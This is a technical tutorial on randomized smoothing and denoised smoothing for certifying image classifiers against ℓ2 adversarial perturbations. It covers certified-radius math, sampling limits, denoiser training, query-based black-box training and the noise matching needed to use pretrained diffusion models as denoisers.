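# Denoised smoothing and diffusion models for certifying pretrained classifiers

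## Randomized smoothing and why an ordinary classifier fails under it

Denoised smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an image cannot alter the label a classifier gives it. It works with a pretrained classifier, whose weights stay unchanged. A second network, the denoiser, processes each image before the classifier does. A procedure called randomized smoothing runs the pair on many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the majority label. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Denoised Smoothing*, using denoisers they trained themselves. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. They reported the best certified accuracies then published for small and medium perturbations on ImageNet, a benchmark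 of photographs in 1,000 classes.

All of the proof lies in the smoothing. The denoiser contributes only accuracy, so the certificate comes first here and the diffusion model last.

### Adversarial examples and the ℓ2 threat model

An attacker can usually find a perturbation δ so small that x + δ looks to a person just like the image x, yet the classifier labels it differently. Researchers call x + δ an adversarial example. Any claim of robustness needs a limit on the size of δ. Researchers in this area mostly limit its ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the color values. An attacker with budget ε may use any δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

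Color values conventionally run from 0 to 1, which makes the budgets look tiny. On the usual 0-to-255 range, a budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). A 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels. Carlini and colleagues report that attacks with half that budget (ε = 0.5) often reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to near 0%.

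Most defenses are empirical, meaning they are tested only against particular attacks. The best in 2019 was adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set. Withstanding an attack proves very little, and stronger attacks later broke many defenses that had looked sound. A certified defense comes with a proof that the label is constant in some region around x. Older proofs analyzed the network layer by layer or bounded how fast its output could change, and none scaled to ImageNet. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predicted labels.

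### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any function from images to labels. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f returns most often under that noise:

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P( f(x + σz) = c ), where z ~ N(0, I).

Here z is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each color value. Suppose f returns its most frequent label, A, with probability pA, and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

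R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.977 becomes about 2. R is the certified radius.

The labels other than A share a probability of 1 − pA, so pB can be no larger than that. Putting 1 − pA in place of pB gives the form in common use:

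R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires f to return the same label on 97.7% of the noisy copies. The requirement falls to 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1.0, but the images are far noisier.

The proof uses no property of f beyond these probabilities. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, so the proof must bound how much of the cloud can leave the region that f labels A. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma (a classical result about optimal hypothesis tests) shows that the worst possible f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that f, the move brings the center of the cloud ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary, so the probability of A becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), and for any other f with the same pA, the probability of A after the move is at least as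 high.

The bound is tight in the sense that, because the worst case exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone. For a particular f, however, it can be very loose. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same label everywhere, even though the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. A small certified radius is therefore no evidence that an adversarial example lies just outside it.

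The choice between the two forms of R matters when the votes are spread over several classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares them. The one-probability form certifies nothing when pA is one half or less, while the two-probability form still can. With pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.10, for instance, the two-probability form gives 0.58σ. Cohen and colleagues chose the one-probability form because, in their experience, most of the votes that do not go to A go to a single runner-up, which makes 1 − pA a fair stand-in for pB. High noise spreads the votes more widely, so the simplification lowers R more.

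### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, CERTIFY, works as follows.

1. Draw a few noisy copies of x (they used 100), run them through f, and take the most frequent label as the guess for A.
2. Draw many fresh copies (they used n = 100,000) and count how often f returns A.
3. Compute from that count a lower bound on pA that holds with probability at least 1 − α. They used the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact bound for counts, with α = 0.001.
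4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because the count for a batch's most common label tends to overstate that label's true probability. If step 1 picks the wrong label, that label will rarely win more than half of the second batch, so the procedure will usually abstain. The chance that CERTIFY returns a label and radius for which the guarantee is false is at most α.

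Take σ = 0.25 and n = 10,000. If 9,000 copies get label A, the lower bound is about 0.89 and the radius about 0.31. With 9,900 votes the radius is about 0.55. With all 10,000 it is 0.80, and no classifier can do better at these settings, because even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt. A classifier whose true pA was α^(1/n) would produce n identical votes with probability α, so the lower bound cannot rise above that value. The ceiling on the radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 it works out like this:

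| Samples n | Highest possible bound on pA | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

This ceiling on the radius is the first thing to check when judging a published certificate. A certified accuracy of zero at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.25, for example, results from the sample count and would be the same for any classifier. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples, while Salman and colleagues used 10,000, as did Carlini and colleagues on ImageNet. The smaller count puts a method at a slight disadvantage in comparisons.

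Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* that cutting the number of samples by a factor of 10 or 100 commonly shrinks the radius by about 20%. The larger cut shrinks it by more than that for images near the ceiling. At σ = 0.25, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 lowers the ceiling from 0.95 to 0.62, or by about a third.

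A system that only has to label images can use far fewer samples than certification requires. Cohen and colleagues give a second procedure for this, PREDICT, which returns the top label if a statistical test finds it clearly ahead of the runner-up and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 cut abstentions from 12% of images to 1%, but raised accuracy only from 65% to 69%. The certificate applies to g, the ideal majority vote over infinitely many noisy copies. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change that majority, but can push the vote close to a tie, so that PREDICT abstains much of the time.

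### Certified accuracy

Each radius applies to one image, so papers describe a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at ε, the share of test images that CERTIFY labels correctly with a radius of at least ε. At ε = 0 this is the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy, meaning its accuracy on clean images. CERTIFY can also certify a wrong label, because the theorem guarantees only that the label stays constant, but such certificates don't count toward certified accuracy. Each certificate can be false with probability up to α, so the published figures are approximate. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction and find it negligible when α is small.

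Their ImageNet results for a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, show the effect of σ. They trained one copy of the network for each noise level, on images with that much noise added. The entries are certified accuracies in percent. The zeros in the first row are due to the ceiling of 0.95.

| Noise level | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
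| σ = 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Papers rarely print all the rows in their main comparison. They usually report the best entry in each column, here 49% at 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0, often with the winning classifier's standard accuracy in brackets. No single classifier achieves all three numbers. The σ = 0.25 model has 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 but no guarantee at 1.0, and the model that reaches 12% at radius 3.0 has only 44% accuracy on clean images. Reporting the best entries is reasonable for comparing methods, since each gets its best setting, but it overstates what one deployed system offers.

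The summary table in the Cohen paper lists σ = 0.50 as the best noise level for radius 2.0, with 19% certified. This must be an error, because the ceiling for σ = 0.50 with 100,000 samples is 1.91. The detailed table in the appendix lists the 19% at σ = 1.00.

### An ordinary classifier under noise

The theorem holds for any f, so a pretrained network can be smoothed unmodified, but the resulting certificates, though valid, are nearly useless. Salman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50, using 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, and compared it with a ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise. The table shows certified accuracy in percent at the best σ, with standard accuracy in brackets.

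| Radius | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with noise in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 (49) | 62 (70) |
| 0.5 | 4 (12) | 52 (70) |
| 0.75 | 2 (12) | 45 (62) |
| 1.0 | 0 (0) | 39 (62) |
| 1.5 | 0 (0) | 29 (50) |

(The 52% at radius 0.5 is three points above the 49% in the Cohen paper. That paper tested 500 images, where sampling error alone is about two points, so the difference means little.)

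At radius 0.5, the smoothed ordinary network classifies only 12% of clean images correctly, as shown in brackets, so it has lost most of its accuracy even without an attacker. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the accuracy of a standard 110-layer network fell to 10%, the same as random guessing.

Cohen and colleagues explain this failure by the geometry of high dimensions, where Gaussian noise almost never lands near its center. A 224 × 224 color image has about 150,000 color values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √150,000, or roughly 97. That is nearly 200 times the length of the largest perturbation covered by a certificate of radius 0.5. Noisy images and natural images therefore hardly overlap, and ordinary training includes no noisy ones. A person can still recognize the picture because the noise is spread across all directions, with a standard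 deviation of only 0.25 along any one of them, including the attacker's.

One remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues did, but this requires a new training run and usually makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and removes the noise before classification. If D is the denoiser, the base classifier becomes f∘D, which outputs f(D(x + σz)) on a noisy image. The theorem covers any function, so the certificate needs no new proof. It applies only to the smoothed combination of denoiser and classifier, and the original network is as fragile as before. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of known strength, which is a much older and easier problem than finding or removing the attacker's perturbation. The better it preserves the information the classifier needs, the larger pA and the radius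 become.

### What a diffusion model does

A diffusion model learns to reverse a gradual noising process. The process starts from a clean image x₀ and takes T steps. A schedule of small variances β₁, β₂ and so on fixes how much noise each step adds:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · z.

Each step shrinks the image slightly and mixes in fresh Gaussian noise z. Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise, so one can jump to any step directly. Write ᾱₜ for the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. Then, in the form given in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025),

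xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z.

As the timestep t grows, ᾱₜ falls from near 1 towards 0, and the image fades into pure noise. Carlini and colleagues write αₜ for what most papers call ᾱₜ, so copying their formulas into existing code can cause errors. Randomized smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so its noisy copies need rescaling before a diffusion model can take them.

In the training procedure described in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), each example combines a random image, timestep and noise sample. The network receives the noisy image xₜ and t and predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction ẑ. One network thus learns to handle every noise level in the schedule, whereas Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each σ.

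It may seem odd to predict the noise when the goal is the image. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which made this parameterization popular, reports that predicting x₀ gave worse samples in early experiments. For denoising the two are interchangeable, as *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) sets out. Given xₜ and a prediction ẑ, solving the equation above for the clean image gives

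x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ẑ) / √ᾱₜ.

This is the model's direct estimate of the clean image, and it takes a single call to the network. Using it as the final result is called one-shot denoising. Because the training loss is a squared error, the ideal estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ, weighted by how likely each one is. These images are nearly identical at low noise but differ at high noise, which makes their average blurry.

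Generating a picture from nothing takes the longer route. It starts from pure noise at timestep T and repeats one update, which *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) writes out in full:

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ · xₜ + bₜ · x̂₀ + sₜ · z.

The schedule sets the weights aₜ = √(1 − βₜ)(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁)/(1 − ᾱₜ) and bₜ = βₜ√ᾱₜ₋₁/(1 − ᾱₜ), and sₜ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise. Each step estimates the clean image again, moves a little way towards it and adds fresh noise, so the image ends up slightly less noisy than before. The last step adds no noise. Multi-step denoising runs the same loop on a real noisy photograph, starting at the timestep that matches its noise instead of at T. Because every step but the last draws new random numbers, two runs from the same noisy photograph generally end in different images.

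## Training a denoiser for a classifier that stays fixed

Salman and colleagues designed denoised smoothing for two kinds of user. A company that runs an image classifier may want a robust version without training and validating a second model. One of its customers may want robust labels but can only send in images. In both cases the classifier stays fixed, so only the network in front of it can be designed. PixelDP, an earlier defense, also put a denoising network before a classifier, but it trained that network only to reconstruct images and then fine-tuned the classifier as well.

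### Why a bad denoiser cannot make the certificate false

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers any base classifier, "deterministic or random", so the denoiser may draw random numbers, as multi-step denoising does. Fresh random draws for each noisy copy keep the votes independent, as the Clopper–Pearson bound requires. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this generality "function independence". The proof holds regardless of how the denoised images look, what data the denoiser was trained on, or whether the attacker has a copy of the denoiser.

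A bad denoiser usually lowers pA, which shrinks the certified radius or makes CERTIFY abstain. At σ = 0.25 with 10,000 samples, 7,000 votes for the top label give a radius of about 0.12, while 9,900 votes give about 0.55.

A denoiser can also produce large but useless certificates. If D turned every input into the same gray square, the classifier would return one label for everything, all 10,000 votes would agree, and CERTIFY would report the highest radius the sample count allows. The guarantee would be true because the label never changes, but the label would nearly always be wrong. Certified accuracy would be low for such a system because it counts only correct labels.

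Salman and colleagues describe how stronger attacks broke earlier defenses that cleaned the image before classification. Unlike denoised smoothing, those defenses tried to remove the attacker's perturbation.

The proof requires that the denoiser receive only the noisy copy of the image. It still holds if the noisy copy is clipped or rounded, because those steps count as part of the base classifier. If a photograph is shrunk before the noise is added, the radius applies to the shrunken image. Changing the denoiser or the classifier requires certifying again.

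### The training objectives

The most common way to train a denoiser is to make it restore the image. The mean squared error (MSE) loss is

L_MSE = average of ‖D(x + σz) − x‖₂²,

taken over training images x and noise draws z. It needs no labels, and the classifier plays no part in it. Its weakness is that all pixels count equally. An error in a patch of sky costs as much as an error in the ear that separates two breeds of dog.

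Salman and colleagues therefore added the classifier to the training. Their stability loss is

L_STAB = average of ℓ_CE( F(D(x + σz)), f(x) ).

F is the frozen classifier's vector of class probabilities, f(x) is the label it gives the clean image, and ℓ_CE is the cross-entropy, here the negative log of the probability that F assigns to that label. The loss is small when the classifier confidently gives the denoised copy the same label as the clean image, so lowering it tends to raise pA. The classifier supplies the targets, so this loss needs no human labels either, but it also trains the denoiser to preserve the classifier's mistakes.

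Replacing f(x) by the true label y gives a third objective,

L_CLF = average of ℓ_CE( F(D(x + σz)), y ).

On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and commercial vision services, training the denoiser with labeled data worked about as well as using the stability loss, and sometimes slightly worse, so the labels brought no gain. A hybrid method trains the denoiser with MSE, then fine-tunes it with the stability loss. The ImageNet experiments used the stability loss only for this fine-tuning, because training with it from scratch took too much compute.

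Because each denoiser handles a single noise level, certifying at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 takes three of them.

### White-box and black-box training

Training the denoiser with the stability loss requires gradients through the classifier. With white-box access, meaning that the defender has the classifier's weights, the gradient passes back through the frozen classifier to the denoised image and then into the denoiser. The optimizer updates only the denoiser.

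With black-box access, the defender can see only the classifier's outputs. Salman and colleagues therefore train the denoiser against surrogates, which are other pretrained classifiers for the same task, and then place it in front of the target classifier. A poor surrogate lowers the certified accuracy but cannot invalidate the certificate, because CERTIFY counts the target's predictions, not the surrogate's.

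A denoiser needs fewer surrogate classifiers if its training begins with MSE. To defend a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues trained 14 other networks as surrogates, with architectures ranging from VGG to MobileNet. Denoisers trained from scratch on the stability loss needed all 14 to work well on the unseen ResNet-110, especially at high noise. Denoisers that began with MSE training did about as well with one surrogate as with 14. A likely reason is that the MSE stage keeps the output close to natural images, which any classifier can handle, whereas a denoiser trained from scratch against a single network can learn to produce patterns that only that network recognizes.

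The ImageNet experiment was a mild test of this transfer because the surrogates for ResNet-50 were ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which share its basic design and training set. Both gave roughly the same certified accuracy.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table gives certified accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, with standard accuracy in brackets. Each entry uses the best noise level for its radius. For comparison, the last column gives results for a ResNet-110 that Salman and colleagues trained on noisy images.

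| Radius | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-10, noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 (67) | 48 (69) | 56 (72) | 45 (81) | 59 (77) |
| 0.5 | 33 (60) | 31 (56) | 41 (62) | 20 (68) | 45 (77) |
| 0.75 | 20 (60) | 19 (56) | 28 (62) | 15 (21) | 31 (65) |
| 1.0 | 14 (38) | 12 (34) | 19 (44) | 13 (21) | 21 (65) |
| 1.25 | 11 (38) | 7 (34) | 16 (42) | 11 (16) | 18 (45) |
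| 1.5 | 6 (38) | 4 (30) | 13 (44) | 10 (16) | 13 (45) |

The denoiser greatly improves certified accuracy. Without it, certified accuracy was 4% at radius 0.5 for the ImageNet network and 7% at radius 0.25 for the CIFAR-10 network. On CIFAR-10 with white-box access, denoised smoothing comes within four percentage points of noise training at every radius. On ImageNet, it trails the noise-trained ResNet-50 by 19 points at radius 0.5.

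The CIFAR-10 black-box results at radii of 0.75 and above are weaker than they look. The test set has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always returned the same label would certify 10% of the images at any radius up to the ceiling, as the gray-square denoiser does. The black-box system also certifies 10% at radius 1.5, where it labels only 16% of clean images correctly. At the smaller radii from 0.75 up, its results are barely better than 10%, and its standard accuracy is at most 21%.

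Results for smaller classifiers suggest that the ImageNet shortfall comes from the denoiser. At radius 0.5, noise training certifies 36% with a ResNet-18, 44% with a ResNet-34 and 52% with a ResNet-50, while white-box denoised smoothing certifies 29%, 32% and 33%. Moving from the ResNet-18 to the ResNet-50 therefore adds 16 points with noise training but only four with denoised smoothing. Salman and colleagues used two published denoising networks, DnCNN and MemNet, plus a wider version of DnCNN, and on ImageNet only DnCNN fitted into GPU memory. They did not claim that these were the best available, and they expected that a better denoiser might improve the results. They also report the best run over the architectures, optimizers and learning rates they tried, so a single ordinary training run may certify less.

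On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, training the denoiser from scratch with the stability loss worked best, with either white-box or black-box access to the classifier. At σ = 0.5 with black-box access, training with MSE alone worked better at small radii, though a lower noise level works better than either objective at those radii. On ImageNet, fine-tuning with the stability loss worked better than MSE alone at every noise level with white-box access, and generally did with black-box access too.

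Denoisers that certify better can produce worse pictures. Salman and colleagues show a photograph of an elephant with noise at σ = 1.0, for which the MSE denoiser returns a cleaner image than the fine-tuned one, whose output has strange artifacts. Yet the fine-tuned denoiser certifies more images. Someone who judges denoisers by eye or by pixel error can therefore pick the wrong one. The only safe way to compare them is to run CERTIFY with each on a sample of images.

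### Training time

The training times below, in hours, are averages over several runs on one P100 GPU for CIFAR-10 and four V100 GPUs for ImageNet. Fine-tuning time is in addition to MSE training time.

| Data and denoiser | MSE | Fine-tuning on stability | Stability from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DnCNN | 0.8 | +0.3 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, wide DnCNN | 3.1 | +0.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MemNet | 2.1 | +0.7 | 20.8 |
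| ImageNet, DnCNN | 8.8 | +36 to +42 | not run |

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two training stages take about 51 hours on four GPUs, or roughly 200 GPU-hours, for each noise level. Most of that time goes to the denoiser itself, because it works at full image resolution. One epoch (a full pass over the training images) takes 6,320 seconds with MSE and 7,620 seconds when the gradient also passes through a ResNet-50. Fine-tuning takes longer than the MSE stage mainly because it ran for 20 epochs instead of five. On CIFAR-10, training from scratch with the stability loss took 600 epochs, which on ImageNet would occupy the four GPUs for more than seven weeks.

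### Training from queries alone

Using a surrogate requires knowing what the target does and having a comparable model. In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) give medical systems as an example where an outsider may be unable to choose a suitable surrogate. They asked whether they could train the denoiser using only input-output queries to the target.

The difficulty is one missing gradient. The defender owns the denoiser and can compute how its output changes with its weights. How the loss changes with the denoised image depends on the hidden classifier, but the defender can estimate it by altering the image slightly, querying again and comparing the two losses. This is zeroth-order optimization, meaning optimization from function values without true gradients. If v is the denoised image, with d color values, one estimator averages over q random directions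 uᵢ of length one:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σᵢ (d/μ) · [ℓ(v + μuᵢ) − ℓ(v)] · uᵢ.

The step μ was 0.005. The variance of this estimate grows in proportion to d/q, so large images need many queries. Changing one color value at a time gives the least noisy estimate but takes d queries, or 3,072 for one CIFAR-10 image. Both methods require the service to return class probabilities, because a step that small hardly ever changes the label.

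Applied directly with 192 random directions, the method reached only 5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, against 30% for the same kind of denoiser trained with true gradients. Zhang and colleagues then placed an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. Its encoder compresses the denoised image to 192 numbers, and its decoder expands them back into an image. They first trained the autoencoder on clean images, then froze the decoder and treated it as part of the black box. This leaves an unknown gradient with only 192 entries, so 192 queries can estimate them one at a time. They trained the denoiser and encoder on a weighted sum, L_MSE + γ · L_STAB.

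This raised certified accuracy from 5% to 36% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 55% at radius 0.25. The 55% is higher than the 52% that Zhang and colleagues measured for a denoiser trained with true gradients, but Salman and colleagues had reported 56% for their white-box version. Training from queries therefore roughly matches white-box training here, and the claim that it does better depends on a weak rerun of the older method. The 55% is clearly higher than the 45% that Salman and colleagues obtained through surrogates.

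Training with estimated gradients is slow. One epoch on CIFAR-10 took about 29 minutes on one GPU, compared with one minute using true gradients, and the full schedule of 600 epochs took about 12 days. At 192 queries for each of the 50,000 training images, the method needs nearly 10 million queries per epoch and almost 6 billion in all. That is impractical with a paid service, but the method makes sense for a black-box model that runs on the defender's own machines.

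Compression also lowers accuracy on larger images. Zhang and colleagues used a ten-class subset of ImageNet, since their hardware could not handle the full set, and compressed each image by a factor of 130. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 43%, compared with 69% using true gradients and no autoencoder. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed the autoencoder in *DeepZero*, a general framework for training networks without gradients, and kept the same 1,152 queries per gradient estimate. The table shows certified accuracy in percent on the ten classes.

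| Radius | True gradients | Queries, with autoencoder | Queries, DeepZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 64 | 86 |
| 0.25 | 82 | 53 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 43 | 62 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 33 | 43 |

Most of the loss therefore came from the autoencoder, and at most seven points came from the estimated gradients. These figures do not carry over to the full ImageNet benchmark, because telling ten classes apart is much easier than telling 1,000.

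Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, instead changed the denoiser to a U-Net, whose skip connections carry fine detail past the network's narrow middle. Their loss combined the stability term with two that pull the classifier's outputs and internal features on denoised images toward those on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, using random directions, they reached 38% without an autoencoder, where Zhang and colleagues had got 5%, and 43% with one.

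Verma and colleagues' results warrant caution. At radius 0.75, the version with an autoencoder certifies 30% when trained with 20 queries per estimate and 23% with 192. More queries should give better gradients, so either the runs vary by several points or the settings changed between experiments. They also found that their U-Net beat a diffusion model as the denoiser, but only when both learned through query-based gradients, which they suspect are unstable for diffusion models. That result doesn't apply to a ready-made diffusion model used unchanged.

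Both CIFAR-10 studies give 0.25 as the noise variance, but it must be the standard deviation. A variance of 0.25 would mean σ = 0.5, which Verma and colleagues list as a separate setting with lower standard accuracy.

### When a custom denoiser is still the right choice

There is now little reason to train a denoiser this way for ordinary photographs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes having to train one as the original method's remaining burden, which pretrained diffusion models then removed. Newer work such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers on diffusion denoisers from the start.

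The clearest exception is data for which no suitable diffusion model exists, such as medical scans or images from an unusual sensor. MSE training needs only unlabeled images of the right kind, and on CIFAR-10 it took one to three hours. How well the method works on such data is an open question. Zhang and colleagues cite medical uses as motivation, but both they and Verma and colleagues tested on photographs and handwritten digits.

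Another exception is certification against perturbations limited in ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, for which randomized smoothing can use uniform noise. Salman and colleagues note that their method also applies if the denoiser is trained on uniform noise, though they did not test this. An off-the-shelf diffusion model is trained only on Gaussian noise. A small denoiser such as the 17-layer DnCNN can also be preferable for speed, since certification runs the denoiser 10,000 times or more per image.

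In these situations, it makes sense to start with MSE training and check the result with CERTIFY. If the classifier's weights are available, the next step is to fine-tune the denoiser on the stability loss. If they aren't, fine-tuning against a single surrogate classifier for the same task will probably be good enough. Training from queries is worthwhile only when no surrogate exists and queries are practically free.

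## Using a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser, step by step

For ordinary photographs, a published diffusion model can replace the custom denoiser at every σ without further training. Randomized smoothing and diffusion models add noise in slightly different ways and use different pixel ranges, so noise levels and pixel values must be converted between them. An error in this conversion can make the certificate useless or false.

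### An earlier attempt with a learned score function

Lee (2021), in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*, a workshop paper, had put a generative model in front of a frozen classifier the year before Carlini and colleagues did. The score function of a distribution is the gradient of the logarithm of its density, so at a noisy image it points towards more probable images. If y = x + σz is the noisy image and s(y; σ) is the score of images with that much noise, the denoiser with the smallest mean squared error is

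x̂ = y + σ² · s(y; σ).

One-shot denoising computes the same estimate. A diffusion model predicts the noise ẑ, which gives x̂ = y − σẑ, so the score is −ẑ/σ. Lee trained one score network for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, each on 20 noise levels between 0.05 and 1.0. These networks certified more images than networks trained on a single noise level.

Lee's method improved unevenly on Salman and colleagues' denoisers. For the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 33% to 41% at radius 0.5 and from 14% to 24% at radius 1.0, though both results were still well below those for a classifier trained on noise. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 41% to 42% at radius 0.5, was the same at 0.75 and 1.0, and fell from 13% to 6% at 1.5.

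Carlini and colleagues suggest that the diffusion models of the time were not good enough. Lee also pointed to the difficulty of estimating a score function for high-dimensional data. The choice of classifier probably mattered as well. Lee kept the ResNets of the earlier work for the main comparison, but found in a side experiment on CIFAR-10 that more accurate classifiers gave higher certified accuracy with the same denoiser. Carlini and colleagues upgraded both the denoiser and the classifier on ImageNet, so their results there don't show how much each change contributed.

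The formula above holds only for Gaussian noise. Lee's work, unlike the later method, includes an iterative version that also removes the Laplace and uniform noise used for ℓ1 certificates. This version uses the same Gaussian-trained network and calls it 32 times per noisy copy. Lee reports results comparable to those of classifiers trained on noise, so anyone who needs ℓ1 certificates could try it before training a denoiser on uniform noise.

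### Matching the two kinds of noise

Randomized smoothing produces noisy copies y = x + σz, while a diffusion model takes images of the form

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z.

Multiplying y by √ᾱₜ gives √ᾱₜ · x + √ᾱₜ · σz. The image term now agrees with the diffusion model's, and the noise term agrees if √ᾱₜ · σ = √(1 − ᾱₜ). Squaring and rearranging gives

σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ, or equivalently ᾱₜ = 1/(1 + σ²).

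This is the noise-matching equation of Carlini and colleagues. It determines the scaling factor √ᾱₜ and, through the model's schedule, the timestep. Because ᾱₜ decreases as t grows, exactly one point on the schedule fits. The simplest way to find it is to pick the nearest value in the model's table of ᾱₜ. The certificate remains valid after rounding to a whole timestep because the noise added to the image still has standard deviation exactly σ.

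Some schedules also allow a formula. For the cosine schedule, where ᾱₜ is proportional to the square of cos( (t/T + s)/(1 + s) · π/2 ) and s is a small constant, Carlini and colleagues solve for t directly. Written with an arcsine, their result is

t = T · ( 1 − (2(1 + s)/π) · arcsin( sin(π/(2 + 2s)) / √(1 + σ²) ) ).

### Converting the pixel range

The σ in these equations must be on the same scale as the model's pixels. Certificates use pixel values from 0 to 1, while the diffusion models that Carlini and colleagues used take values from −1 to 1. The conversion is x → 2x − 1, which doubles every distance between images, including the standard deviation of the noise. With σ on the 0-to-1 scale, the equation becomes

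ᾱₜ = 1/(1 + 4σ²).

The table gives the values for the three usual noise levels. Timesteps run from 1 to 1,000. The linear schedule is the usual one, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, and the cosine schedule uses s = 0.008.

| σ for pixels 0 to 1 | σ for pixels −1 to 1 | ᾱₜ | Scaling factor √ᾱₜ | Timestep, linear | Timestep, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.894 | 145 | 290 |
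| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 259 | 496 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 397 | 702 |

The timestep therefore depends on the model, but ᾱₜ does not. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) published their own implementation of the Carlini procedure to compare with *DensePure*, a later variant of the method. Their implementation uses a linear schedule of 1,000 steps on ImageNet and the cosine formula on CIFAR-10.

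There are two equivalent ways to handle the doubling. Carlini and colleagues work on the −1-to-1 scale and divide the final radius by two. Xiao and colleagues' code uses the original σ for the noise and the radius, and doubles it only to compute the scaling factor and the timestep. The second way leaves fewer chances for error because everything outside the denoiser stays on the 0-to-1 scale.

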